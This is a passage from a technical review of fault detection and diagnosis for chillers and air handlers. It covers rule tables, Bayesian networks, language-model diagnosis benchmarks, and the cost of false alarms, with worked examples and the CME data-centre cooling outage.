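The published results give a component and a failure type for each sensor with a large error. The table below adds up the error shares by failure type. The types have numbers instead of names because the data are anonymised.

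| Failure type | Components | Share of error, dataset 8 | Share of error, dataset 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57.77% | 74.53% |
| 2 | 3 | 11.94% | 5.55% |
| 3 | 10 and 12 | none listed | 11.38% |
| 5 | 13 | 9.33% | none listed |

Failure type 1 clearly dominates in both anomalies. But every listed sensor on component 1 has failure type 1, so in these results the failure type gives no information beyond the component. The paper shows only the table rows for these two anomalies, so the full table may make finer distinctions.

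The method also discards the sign of each reconstruction error, which a symptom table would use. It squares the errors, so a temperature 5 °C too high and one 5 °C too low look the same. Keeping the signs would be easy, but they would not always be reliable. In the three-sensor example in the previous section, one false high reading made two healthy sensors appear too low.

Holly and colleagues conclude from their results that root-cause analysis is possible without labelled training data. The results show that the steps can run from start to finish, but not how often the table gives the right cause, because the study does not compare the table's causes with confirmed ones.

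### What a table adds and where it fails

*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* describes where such tables usually come from.

This 2026 paper mentions failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. They can then use the results to look up which sensors should respond to a given failure and which failures could explain a given reading.

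When labels are scarce, the main advantage of a table is that it can cover faults the plant has never had. An engineer can work out that a restricted liquid line will make liquid back up in the condenser, even with no recording of that fault. A technician can also check the reasoning. If low subcooling is the main evidence for a leak, the technician can confirm or refute that reading by independently measuring the liquid line's temperature and pressure.

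A look-up table can also keep a system from reporting a more specific diagnosis than the symptoms support. If the symptoms match two rows equally well, the system can list both faults and the measurement that would distinguish them. A classifier that always returns one fault gives a technician less information.

A look-up table cannot identify a fault it does not list. Rossi and Braun's table has no row for air in the refrigerant, which raises the condenser pressure much as dirt does. The best match would probably be a fouled condenser, and cleaning the coil would not help. A technician could test for air by stopping the compressor, letting the condenser settle at the surrounding temperature, and comparing its pressure with the refrigerant's boiling pressure at that temperature. A higher pressure in the condenser would suggest air. Engineers can reduce such misdiagnoses by setting a minimum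 score, below which the system reports no match.

A table also cannot correct a wrong sensor ranking. If smearing puts a healthy sensor first, a sensor table will return that sensor's component. A correct ranking can mislead too. When the heating substation's pump was failing, the top-ranked sensor was a working thermometer in the storage tank.

Someone has to update the table when the plant changes. If a contractor replaces a fixed expansion device with a valve that controls superheat, several signs in the table may no longer hold. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* notes that large sets of rules are hard to maintain because the rules depend on one another.

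### Rules for air handlers and whole buildings

The best-known rules for air handlers are a set of 28 that Schein and colleagues at NIST derived from mass and energy balances. The software uses the valve and damper commands to work out whether the unit is heating, cooling with outdoor air or cooling with chilled water, then applies the rules for that mode.

One rule that applies in every occupied mode checks whether the mixed air is warmer than both the outdoor and return air. Mixing two airstreams cannot produce this result, so at least one sensor is probably wrong. Another rule checks whether the supply air is still too warm when the cooling valve is fully open. This symptom has many possible causes, including a fouled coil, a leaking heating valve and a problem with the chilled water.

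If the leak in the invented chiller left its water too warm, this second rule could raise an alarm at every air handler the chiller served. Schein and Bushby (2005) developed 17 further rules to trace such alarms to their source in *A Simulation Study of a Hierarchical, Rule-Based Method for System-Level Fault Detection*. If the chilled water is above its setpoint, their system reports a chiller-plant fault and suppresses alarms from the air handlers and terminal units. If many terminal units on one air handler report faults, the system reports a possible fault in that air handler.

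The rules were tested on a simulated three-storey office with nine zones and three air handlers. The simulations covered 19 faults and normal operation, each for one week in February, July and October. The weeks of normal operation produced no alarms. When a terminal unit was scheduled to run while its air handler was off, the rules correctly attributed the fault to the air handler.

A duct-pressure setpoint that was far too low was harder to diagnose. The air-handler rules could not detect it, so the system had to infer it from fault alarms at several terminal units. At times only one unit had an alarm, and the system wrongly identified that unit as the cause. The main diagnosis was still correct in July, when the air handler produced the most alarms, but not in October.

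These tests could not measure one drawback of the suppression rules, because each simulation contained only one fault. If a chiller and a terminal unit both had faults, the terminal unit's fault would stay hidden until someone repaired the chiller. A false chiller alarm could also hide every fault in the air handlers.

The 28 air-handler rules were also one of the three algorithms in Lin and colleagues' blind test. None of the three gave a correct diagnosis on more than 66% of faulty days.

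### Separating faults that overlap

Li and Braun addressed simultaneous faults with decoupling features, calculated quantities that ideally respond to only one fault each. For a leaking compressor valve, the feature is the difference between the measured discharge temperature and the temperature expected from the conditions at the compressor's inlet and outlet. In the worked example, the discharge temperature was 6 °C too high. The hotter incoming vapour and the lower evaporator pressure would account for most or all of that, so the feature would stay near zero and there would no longer be reason to suspect the valve.

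Decoupling also helps when effects cancel. Suppose a small condenser normally rejects 12 kW into 1.0 cubic metre of air per second, which warms the air by 10 °C. A leak cuts the heat to 9.6 kW and dirt cuts the airflow to 0.8 cubic metres per second. The air still warms by 10 °C, so the symptom table registers no change. But the airflow calculated from the heat is

9.6 ÷ (1.2 × 10) = 0.8 cubic metres per second,

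where 1.2 is the heat in kilojoules that warms a cubic metre of air by 1 °C. The 20% loss of airflow is now visible.

*Detection and Diagnosis of Multiple-Dependent Faults (MDFDD) of Water-Cooled Centrifugal Chillers* (Dou and Zmeureanu, 2022) describes how Kim and Braun extended this approach. Kim and Braun used calculated quantities to estimate several faults at once in a laboratory rooftop unit, along with each fault's share of the efficiency loss. Dou and Zmeureanu object that existing buildings rarely have such detailed measurements. They add that attributing an abnormal discharge temperature to the valve alone ignores the possibility of a faulty sensor.

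Their own method works backwards from an abnormal reading. For example, a model predicts the chiller's power use from the temperature and flow of the chilled water and the flow of refrigerant. If the measured power differs too much from the prediction, rules check whether the inputs are also abnormal. The method then classifies the power use, one or more inputs, or both as faulty. For the invented chiller, it might trace abnormal power use to a low refrigerant flow, but another step would have to identify the leak.

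Dou and Zmeureanu developed the models with data from the central cooling plant of an institutional building. The data contained no recorded faults, so they inserted artificial ones. An artificial fault that changes only one column of data resembles a sensor error, but they left sensor faults for other work.

That omission is important because several of the method's quantities come from the same sensors. The calculated cooling load is proportional to the water flow, and the efficiency and refrigerant flow are both proportional to the cooling load. A water-flow sensor that reads 10% low would therefore make all three look 10% low.

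### Bayesian networks

A diagnostic Bayesian network replaces the signs in a table with probabilities. It combines how common each fault is with how often that fault produces each symptom, using Bayes' rule:

P(F | S) = P(S | F) × P(F) ÷ P(S),

where F is a fault and S is the observed symptoms.

Suppose the invented chiller has no subcooling measurement, and either a leak or a restricted liquid line must be present. If leaks are four times as common as restricted lines and both faults produce the other symptoms equally often, the probability of a leak is 80%. An engineer then adds a subcooling sensor, which gives a low reading. If 80% of leaks and 10% of restricted lines produce low subcooling, the odds of a leak rise from 4:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%.

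Without labelled faults, the claim that leaks are four times as common as the other fault may be little more than a guess. The guess matters less when a reading strongly favours one fault. Even if the two faults were equally common, low subcooling would raise the probability of a leak from 50% to 89%.

A full network needs a probability for every combination of faults that can affect a symptom, so a symptom with five possible faults needs 32. Many designers use a simplification called noisy-OR, which needs only one probability per fault. If a leak causes low subcooling 80% of the time and a fouled condenser does so 50% of the time, the two together cause it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Under noisy-OR, adding a fault can never make a symptom less likely. The method therefore works for faults that push a reading in the same direction, but it cannot represent a leak and a fouled condenser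 cancelling each other's effects on the condensing temperature.

In *Fault detection and diagnosis for heat recovery ventilation using 4S3F method*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian network on an air handler in a working Dutch office. They introduced 17 common faults and collected data with an extensive set of sensors. They then removed some sensors' readings from the data to imitate two simpler installations, so the faults were the same in all three tests.

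| Sensors | Faults correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Rich | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Standard | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Limited | 4 of 17 (24%) |

The sensor sets are based on American and Dutch guidelines and a survey of real installations, so the drop from 15 to 9 is relevant to ordinary buildings. However, the sample is only 17 faults. If these count as independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is about 64% to 99%.

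Wang and colleagues found that measurements from some extra sensors introduced conflicting evidence and made the diagnosis worse. An engineer adding a sensor therefore has to decide how much weight to give the symptoms it detects.

### A shared vocabulary for faults

Tables from different suppliers are hard to combine because they use different names for the same fault and sometimes list symptoms as faults. Chen and colleagues developed an ontology for HVAC systems called FDD-ON, a formal vocabulary that also records how its terms relate to one another. It contains 469 fault types and 468 symptoms. Each name has four parts, as in "AHU-OutdoorAir-Damper-Leakage", and software can search the links between faults and symptoms.

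The ontology also separates a fault from its cause. A damper may be stuck because a wire has come loose or because its motor has failed. Both causes may produce identical readings, but reattaching the wire takes a few minutes, while repairing the motor may require a new part. Chen and colleagues say that records of such underlying causes are rarely available.

FDD-ON has a matching name for every fault type in the public datasets it was checked against, and it covers 81% to 100% of the measurement types, depending on the dataset. These figures measure how complete the vocabulary is, not how accurately a system using it would diagnose faults. The links from symptoms to faults can also be very broad. For example, abnormal airflow from a terminal unit is linked to 26 classes of possible fault.

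The current version does not represent one fault causing another, and it links symptoms to causes only within one type of equipment. It therefore could not trace warm air at an air handler to a refrigerant leak in the chiller, which the building-wide rules can partly do.

### Rules and diagnoses from language models

Language models can write rules, choose between causes or search manuals for an explanation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies, nine of them mainly about fault detection and diagnosis. Six of the nine used historical data from working buildings, but none tested a system in live use.

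One study in the review combined automatically discovered rules with GPT-4o and reached 89.1% accuracy on data from a real office. In another, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on laboratory air-handler faults scored above 98% on air-handler data from Berkeley Lab without further training, but it had to be fine-tuned separately for terminal units and for chillers. A third system used maintenance manuals to answer questions about chillers and made 31.2% fewer unsupported statements than a standard retrieval system. Neubauer and colleagues warn that such systems fail when the manuals or tables behind them are incomplete or out of date, so these still have to be maintained.

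*Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* reports that rules that a language model wrote and refined had a precision of 0.968 and a recall of 0.859 on Berkeley Lab data. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.926, but the score calculated from that precision and recall is 0.910, only slightly above the best competing method's 0.902. The scoring was also generous, because flagging a single reading counted as detecting the whole fault. The researchers want the system to explain each fault to an operator, but they measured only detection.

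*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose a suitable inspection or repair after a rule is triggered. It turned 118 expert rules, most often for air handlers, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. The best of 29 models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. With ten possible answers instead of the usual four, the best model's score fell by 13.8 percentage points.

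The most worrying result came from reversing the conditions in a rule, for example from a high temperature to a low one. The best model still chose the original answer 63% of the time, even though it was now wrong. Symptom tables depend on the difference between high and low, because low subcooling suggests a leak while high subcooling suggests a restricted liquid line.

The main test may also have been easier than real diagnosis. De Silva and colleagues took many of the wrong answers from the rules least similar to the correct one, whereas a technician often has to choose between faults with nearly the same symptoms. The correct answers came from the expert rules, so a high score shows agreement with the experts but not that the repair would have worked. Many questions came from the same rule, so the researchers estimate that the 6,690 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent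 ones.

*FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tests the links in a sensor table more directly, with questions about sensors and failure modes drawn from ISO documents. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) has models diagnose a simulated appliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the fault in one turn in 61.1% of cases, and no other model exceeded 60%. Three open-weight models scored between 12.6% and 14.7%. Newer models may do better. A test on cooling equipment would need to use faults that share most of their symptoms and take the correct answers from confirmed repairs.

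## What false alarms cost

A false alarm costs money once someone acts on it. The operator pays for a technician to visit a plant that has no fault, and the visit may lead to a needless repair. Some needless repairs also do harm. For example, adding refrigerant to a chiller that already has enough can damage the compressor.

False alarms also cause problems that are harder to trace. While a technician checks a healthy chiller, a real fault elsewhere goes unrepaired. After enough false alarms, staff may stop responding even to correct ones. The operator's accounts will record the resulting loss as a breakdown, although false alarms helped to cause it.

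The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the cost of a missed failure, which varies far more than the cost of a technician's visit.

### A cooling failure at a data centre

On the evening of 27 November 2025, CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, halted its futures and options markets because its data centre near Chicago had overheated. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperatures inside passed 38 °C even though it was cold outside. The outage lasted about ten hours and disrupted trading from Tokyo to London. In October the exchange had handled more than 26 million contracts a day on average.

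CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, blamed human error. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. After the outage, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne. Much of the cost fell on traders who could not adjust their positions at the end of the month, and a repair bill would not include those losses.

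Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential analysis showing that CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. local time, more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the information it had indicated a brief outage. An early, correct alarm therefore prevents losses only if the people who receive it can fix the fault or limit the damage.

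Cooling failures in hospitals can delay treatment as well as cost money. Several chillers at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, failed during a heatwave in June 2026. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) reported high temperatures in operating theatres, heart-catheter laboratories and scanning rooms. Engineers restored full cooling within three days, but the trust had to postpone some planned procedures.

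### How many alarms are real

Failures like these are rare, so most alarms about them will be false. In a hypothetical fleet of chillers, one failure develops per 1,000 unit-days (a unit-day is one machine monitored for one day), or about one per machine every 2.7 years. The detector makes one decision per machine per day, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

In 1,000 unit-days, it raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. The general formula is

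precision = b × r ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f],

where b is the share of unit-days with a developing failure, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Here precision is 0.9 ÷ 10.89, or about 8%, so roughly 11 alarms in 12 are false. If each machine had a failure only every five years, precision would be below 5%.

Better recall would hardly raise precision. A detector that caught every failure would have a precision of 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47% with no improvement in recall.

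A precision of 8% sounds poor, but it may be good enough. If a visit costs V and a correct alarm avoids a loss of L, acting on an alarm with precision p gains an average of pL − V. The operator breaks even when

p = V ÷ L.

If a visit costs $300 and catching a real fault avoids a $20,000 loss (both figures are invented), the break-even precision is 1.5%. The detector's precision is more than five times that, so responding to an alarm gains about $1,350 on average.

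L has to be the loss that the alarm prevents. If technicians prevent only half of the failures they are warned about, L falls to $10,000 and the break-even precision doubles to 3%. If instead one false alarm in four leads to $500 of needless repairs, the average cost of a false alarm rises from $300 to $425, and the break-even precision rises from 1.5% to 2.1%.

### Setting the threshold by cost

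An operator who lowers the threshold until precision falls to 1.5% has gone too far, because the savings from correct alarms then only just cover the cost of all the visits. The operator should stop lowering the threshold once the additional alarms save less than their visits cost.

The table compares three thresholds for the same invented fleet, again at $300 per visit. The last two columns give the net gain per 1,000 unit-days.

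| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Net gain, $20,000 loss | Net gain, $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 29% | $15,200 | $79,200 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 8% | $14,700 | $86,700 |
| Low | 95% | 4% | 2% | $6,700 | $82,700 |

When a failure costs $20,000, the break-even precision is 1.5%. All three thresholds exceed it, but the high one gives the largest net gain. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds about eight alarms per 1,000 unit-days, of which only 0.1 (1.2%) is correct, so the added alarms cost more than they save. When a failure costs $100,000, the break-even precision is 0.3% and the same alarms are well worth having.

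Two plants with the same chillers and detector may need different thresholds if one cools offices and the other cools an exchange. Statistical rules such as three standard deviations don't account for this difference. Calculating a threshold for each plant requires the detector's recall at each possible threshold, though, and an operator without confirmed faults has to guess it.

The calculation also leaves out how the alarms affect staff. At the low threshold, each healthy machine would raise a false alarm about every 25 days. The net gain in the table depends on staff investigating later alarms as carefully as the first.

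### A fault that only wastes energy

Detecting efficiency faults requires much higher precision because finding one saves much less. Li and Braun worked out the economics for a rooftop unit serving the play area of a fast-food restaurant in Oakland, California. Their method found four simultaneous faults: low refrigerant, a restricted liquid line, a dirty condenser, and a dirty evaporator. Together these had cut the unit's cooling capacity by an average of 32%.

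Correcting all four would have saved about $252 a year, with $107 from electricity and $145 from reduced wear. The service would have cost about $500 if done in one trip, so it would have paid for itself in about two years. The estimate leaves out the chance of an early compressor failure, which would have cost about $1,000. It also assumes an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the saving would be larger at today's prices in many places.

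If the repair lasts five years, a correct alarm gains 5 × $252 − $500 = $760. A false alarm costs a visit, again assumed to be $300. Since the $500 already includes the technician's trip, the break-even condition is

760 × p = 300 × (1 − p),

which gives a precision of 28%. If the coils are dirty again and the refrigerant has leaked out after three years, the gain is only $256 and the break-even precision is 54%. These figures are for four faults that together removed a third of the unit's capacity. A single mild one could easily save too little to justify a special visit, even if the alarm was certain to be correct.

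The operator can often avoid the special visit, because a dirty coil can usually wait until a technician is on site for something else. If checking it then costs $50, the break-even precision for the five-year repair falls from 28% to about 6%. A detector that separates urgent alarms from those that can wait is therefore worth more than an equally precise one that doesn't.

Even a correct alarm does not always justify immediate work. Most of the 21 units that Li and Braun investigated had faults, but only nine justified immediate service. At the restaurant, the return air reached 31 °C, so comfort was a further reason to act.

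Li and Braun estimated that automated fault detection would save $662 a year on that unit. Of that, $252 would come from lower operating costs and $410 from fewer preventive inspections, less time spent on diagnosis, less unnecessary service and better scheduling. Most of the expected saving was therefore in labour, and frequent false alarms would add labour.

### The Purdue tests

The most thorough attempt to put a value on correct and incorrect diagnoses came from Purdue University. In *Evaluating Fault Detection and Diagnostics Tools with Simulations of Multiple Vapor Compression Systems*, Yuill, Cheung and Braun (2014) tested tools for rooftop units and other small air conditioners. They gave each tool data from a machine in a known condition and sorted its answer into one of six outcomes. The last column of the table gives the likely consequence if a technician follows the answer.

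| Outcome | The tool's answer | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Identifies the machine's true condition | The right repair, or none |
| False alarm | Reports a fault when there is no significant one | Needless work |
| Misdiagnosis | Detects a fault but names the wrong one | Needless work, and the fault remains |
| Missed detection | Reports no fault in a faulty machine | The fault remains |
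| No diagnosis | Detects a fault but cannot name it | Further investigation |
| No response | Cannot give an answer in these conditions | Much the same as having no tool |

Separating false alarms from misdiagnoses is useful because, although both can lead to needless work, only a misdiagnosis leaves an actual fault unrepaired. A simple count of alarms on faulty machines would include misdiagnoses as successes.

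The researchers defined a significant fault by its effect on performance. They calculated a fault impact ratio (FIR) for cooling capacity and another for the coefficient of performance (COP), which is the cooling delivered per unit of electricity:

FIR = performance with the fault ÷ performance without the fault.

A fault that reduces both by 4% has a ratio of 96%. An alarm for this fault is correct if the threshold is 97.5%, because the machine counts as faulty, but false if the threshold is 95%, because the machine counts as healthy. The user can choose the threshold, which avoids arguments about whether a 1% loss of airflow deserves an alarm.

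An alarm counted as false only if both ratios were above the threshold and the refrigerant charge was below 105% of the correct amount. The charge limit is there because too much refrigerant can improve performance while putting the compressor at risk. In *An Evaluator for FDD Algorithms*, a presentation from the same year, Yuill and Braun (2014) also excluded machines with very high superheat or almost none.

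### More false alarms in simulation

Yuill and colleagues began with 607 laboratory scenarios from nine air conditioners, all in steady operation. The machine had a fault in 494 of these, and 216 of those faults were too much or too little refrigerant. Many tests took place at or near a standard rating condition with outdoor air at 35 °C. Some levels of fault impact had too few cases for a meaningful result. A developer could program a tool to recognise the 607 scenarios and return the right answers, which would be a serious problem if a building code required tools to pass the test.

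The researchers therefore built simulation models of eight air conditioners and generated 14,074 scenarios that covered the fault types, severities and weather conditions evenly. Each operating condition took an average of 29 seconds to simulate, so the team also began training neural networks to imitate the models and produce new test data quickly. With new data for each test, developers could not memorise the answers.

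The published comparison covers three widely used tools. Tool A is part of California's building energy code and diagnoses only refrigerant charge, Tool B came from a commercial vendor, and Tool C was designed for utility-sponsored maintenance programmes. At thresholds of 97.5% and below, their false-alarm rates were 1.33 to 1.75 times as high in simulation as with the laboratory data. Tool B's rate was the lowest in both tests and changed least between them.

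Yuill and colleagues suggest the increase occurred because developers had probably concentrated on refrigerant charge, the most common fault in the laboratory data, and because the simulations included more weather conditions far from the standard one. An even spread of faults and weather is fairer to different tools than the laboratory collection, but it does not match how often each occurs on real roofs, so the simulated rates are not forecasts for the field.

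False-alarm rates stayed fairly flat as the researchers loosened the definition of a healthy machine, especially in simulation. They had expected the rates to rise, because larger faults, which tools should detect more often, would then count as insignificant. Many of the alarms therefore seem to have had little to do with how much a fault affected the machine.

Tool C missed very few faults, mainly because it reported a fault almost every time. In simulation, only 108 of its 8,726 answers were "no fault", and in 99 of those 108 cases the machine did have a fault, though one with little effect on efficiency. The tool would have scored highly if it had been evaluated only on recall.

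### Putting a price on each outcome

Rates for six outcomes make tools hard to compare, since one may have fewer false alarms and another fewer misdiagnoses. Yuill and Braun (2017), in *A figure of merit for overall performance and value of AFDD tools*, combined them into a single figure in dollars, called V. (AFDD stands for automated fault detection and diagnosis.) It is the average gain from using the tool on a maintenance visit, compared with doing the same maintenance without it. In outline,

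V = Σ P(s) × [savings from the tool's answer − cost of the resulting service],

summed over all scenarios s.

The weight P(s) is the probability of the scenario. The early version in the 2014 presentation combines the probability that a technician uses the tool at a given outdoor temperature with the probabilities of each fault type and severity. Service costs depend on the tool's diagnosis, since cleaning a coil costs less than replacing a compressor. Correct diagnoses save money by reducing energy use and wear. At that stage, the researchers had not decided what cost to assign when a tool gave no response or no diagnosis.

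An invented example shows how such a sum can be negative. A tool correctly diagnoses half of all faulty machines, misdiagnoses 30% and misses 20%. It raises false alarms on 40% of healthy machines. A correct diagnosis is worth $200 after the cost of the repair, and a false alarm or misdiagnosis leads to $120 of needless work. A missed fault counts as zero because the technician would also have missed it without the tool.

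| Outcome | 30 of 100 machines faulty | 60 of 100 machines faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 15 × $200 = $3,000 | 30 × $200 = $6,000 |
| Misdiagnosis | 9 × −$120 = −$1,080 | 18 × −$120 = −$2,160 |
| Missed detection | 6 × $0 = $0 | 12 × $0 = $0 |
| False alarm | 28 × −$120 = −$3,360 | 16 × −$120 = −$1,920 |
| Total for 100 visits | −$1,440 | $1,920 |

The same tool loses about $14 per visit in one group of machines and gains about $19 in the other. False alarms cause about three-quarters of the loss from wrong answers when 30 machines are faulty, but misdiagnoses cause more of it than false alarms when 60 are. Yuill and Braun also call the prevalence of faults an important but uncertain input to their calculation.

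The evaluation covered six real tools and two idealised ones. Five of the six real tools had a negative V, so they did more harm than good. The sixth gained about $10 per ton of cooling capacity on a typical visit, roughly half the maximum possible value. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling.) For a five-ton rooftop unit, that is about $50 a visit, compared with about $100 for a perfect tool.

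V is a net figure, so a negative value does not by itself show whether false alarms or misdiagnoses did more damage. The two problems could need different remedies. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms, but a tool that often confuses a leak with a restricted liquid line needs better diagnostic rules or another sensor.

Five of the six tools failed, which is a bad result for tools already in use, but that result depends on assumed prices and on fault frequencies that nobody knows well. If faults were much more common than the researchers assumed, some of the five might have had a positive value. Six tools are also too few to represent the market, and current versions may be better.

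### What carries over to learned detectors

The Purdue researchers tested diagnostic protocols that technicians use to spot-check air conditioners during maintenance visits. The researchers' dollar values therefore cannot be applied to anomaly detectors that learn normal operation from a plant's history, such as an autoencoder monitoring a refrigeration plant.

Continuous monitoring can produce more false alarms than spot checks, even at a lower false-alarm rate, because it tests the machine more often. On a healthy machine, a spot-check tool with a 20% false-alarm rate, used once a year, produces on average two false alarms in ten years. A detector that tests the machine daily, with a rate of only 1%, produces between three and four every year. Each of these may also require a special visit, while the user of a spot-check tool is already on site.

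On the other hand, a continuous detector can collect more evidence before raising an alarm, and it can find a fault months before the next scheduled visit. It also does not have to specify a repair. An operator who receives an alarm about unusual readings may first check them on a screen, which costs much less than replacing a part because of a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers rarely report the performance of learned detectors in monetary terms. The usual measures, such as precision, recall and F1, leave out the cost of an error. Frank and colleagues observed in 2019 that far more effort had gone into developing building fault detection and diagnosis (FDD) algorithms than into assessing them, and that the resulting uncertainty had held back their adoption.

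An operator can still calculate how much a correct alarm must save to cover the cost of visits. By the earlier estimate, roughly 28% of alarms from the heating-substation detector of Roelofs and colleagues would be correct in everyday use. If each alarm leads to a $300 visit, the average correct alarm must save at least $1,070. Because the false-alarm rate is uncertain, this figure could be anywhere from about $460 to $2,500.

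The saving also has to come from acting early. If a technician would have made the same repair after the customer's call, the alarm saved only the value of the average 3.9 days' warning. That might be very little for a substation that is slightly too cool, but even a few hours could be worth far more than $1,070 for a cold store full of frozen food.

### Alarms waiting for attention

False alarms also take staff time away from real faults. Crowe and colleagues cite earlier findings that building analytics software, including FDD tools, can overload operators with data. This is plausible given their own count of reported faults, which averaged 245 per building per month. From their averages per machine, they calculate that a large building with 30 air handlers and 445 air terminal units would have 535 reported faults a month, while a small one with three air handlers and 15 terminal units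 would have 24.

If each report took 20 minutes to examine, staff would spend about 178 hours a month on the large building, more than one full-time job, and eight hours on the small one, before repairing anything. The study counted each fault only once per machine per month but counted it again if it persisted into the next month, so there were fewer new problems than these totals suggest.

Some faults stayed on the reports for a large share of the monitored days. Crowe and colleagues could not tell whether operators had judged them unimportant or found them too difficult or expensive to fix. They recommend software that ranks faults by likely effect and automatic correction of some simple ones, such as miscalibrated sensors, neither of which requires operators to examine every report.

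Nuclear plant operators have monitoring centres with staff dedicated to examining alarms. *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2021) reports that such a centre typically has a backlog of tens to hundreds of anomalies, which often wait days or weeks to be examined. The tools that raise these alarms work much like the detectors described earlier.

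Farber and colleagues name false positives as a primary cause of the backlog. They usually trace these to oversensitive settings that treat only a narrow range of operation as normal. Others arise because a model does not suit the process or lacks an input that would have explained the unusual reading. In a cooling plant, a detector without outdoor humidity as an input could raise a false alarm of this kind on a humid afternoon. A building team with no monitoring centre will probably find a backlog harder to clear than a nuclear plant would.

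A small excess of alarms is enough to create a backlog. With the invented failure and false-alarm rates used earlier, a fleet of 1,000 chillers would produce an average of 10.89 alarms a day. A team that can examine ten a day falls behind by 0.89 alarms daily. After 100 days, 89 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits almost nine days to be examined.

If these failures take a week to develop, the team will then reach every one too late. The detector still has 90% recall, but it no longer prevents any failures. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point, from 1% to 0.9%, would bring the average down to 9.89 alarms a day, which the team could just about handle.

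The team could also examine new alarms first and drop those it could not reach the same day. It would then see about 92% of alarms in time and could respond to about 83% of failures. Ranking alarms by expected loss would work even better if the ranking were accurate. Both approaches mean deliberately ignoring some alarms, but the team chooses which ones, whereas staff who no longer trust a detector will ignore real alarms along with false ones.

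### Measured savings

Organisations that use FDD software report saving energy despite the false alarms. Lin and colleagues found a median saving of 8% among 26 organisations with 550 buildings between them. A later study by Lin and others, cited by Crowe and colleagues, found a median saving of 9% of whole-building energy use. The software typically paid for itself in less than two years.

These figures come from organisations that chose to buy the software and may have been unusually willing to act on its reports. A whole-building figure cannot show which alarms produced the saving. Some of the saving might have been possible without continuous monitoring. Crowe and colleagues cite a median saving of 6% from commissioning existing buildings, in which engineers periodically check and correct the controls. That figure comes from a separate study covering over 1,500 buildings, so the gap between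 6% and 9% does not measure what continuous monitoring adds.

Labour makes up about three-quarters of the annual cost that users reported. The median initial price was $8 per monitoring point, which is a single sensor reading or command. The software then cost $2.70 per point per year, and labour cost $8 per point per year. For an installation with 1,300 points, the median size, that is $10,400 at the start and about $13,900 a year afterwards.

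At these prices, an 8% saving covers the annual cost if the energy bill for the monitored buildings is at least $174,000. If false alarms doubled the labour, the annual cost would rise to about $24,300 and the break-even energy bill to about $304,000. A large owner might still save money, while a small one could lose money on software that detects the same faults.

These savings are compatible with the poor results from Purdue because the economics are different. Faults in air handlers are common, so a larger share of the alarms can be correct than when the target is a failure that occurs once in 1,000 unit-days. Building staff can also dismiss many false reports from a desk, or stop them by correcting the software's settings. Delay also costs less. If an air handler starts heating and cooling the same air in January and someone fixes it in March, the building still avoids that waste for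 the rest of the year.

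## Keeping a detector reliable after installation

A detector that performed well on historical data must also work in a plant that keeps changing, where staff have limited time to deal with alarms. Operators can limit the risk by introducing it in stages. In a silent trial, the software records its alarms but nobody acts on them. In advisory use, staff see the alarms and decide what to do. In the final stage, an alarm automatically creates a work order for a technician to visit the plant. Wrong alarms waste more staff time at each stage, so the operator needs stronger evidence that the detector is reliable before moving to the next one.

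### From silent trial to automatic work orders

*Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025), a proof-of-concept study for AI data centres, recommends starting in monitoring-only mode and moving gradually to automated alerts and responses. Its requirements for everyday use include tests at several data centres and more than six months of stability testing under real workloads. For a chiller, six months could miss the summer, so a full year is safer. The study did not compare its detector with simple alarm limits. A monitoring-only period allows that comparison with little extra work, because the plant's existing alarms are already running.

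The engineer should keep the model and threshold unchanged throughout the silent trial, store every score, and compare the alarms with call-outs and repairs. Because staff don't routinely act on alarms during the trial, failures run their usual course. Once staff do act on them, a technician may prevent a failure by tightening a loose connection. The records then show an alarm and no failure, which looks like a false alarm unless the technician wrote down what was wrong. Someone should still read the most serious alarms during the trial, since few operators would accept a cold store warming up in order to keep the data clean.

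Before a detector moves from trial to advisory use, the operator needs to know that staff can handle the number of alarms and that enough of them are real to justify the visits. Technicians can find this out by checking a sample of the trial's alarms soon after they occur.

Automatic work orders need evidence that each type of alarm is reliable, because overall precision can be good even when one type is nearly always wrong. If technicians confirm 20 out of 20 independent alarms for a particular fault, precision for that type is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The diagnosis also has to be right, since the work order tells the technician which parts to bring. The software also needs a rule against duplicates, or a fault that triggers an alarm every day for three weeks could create 21 orders.

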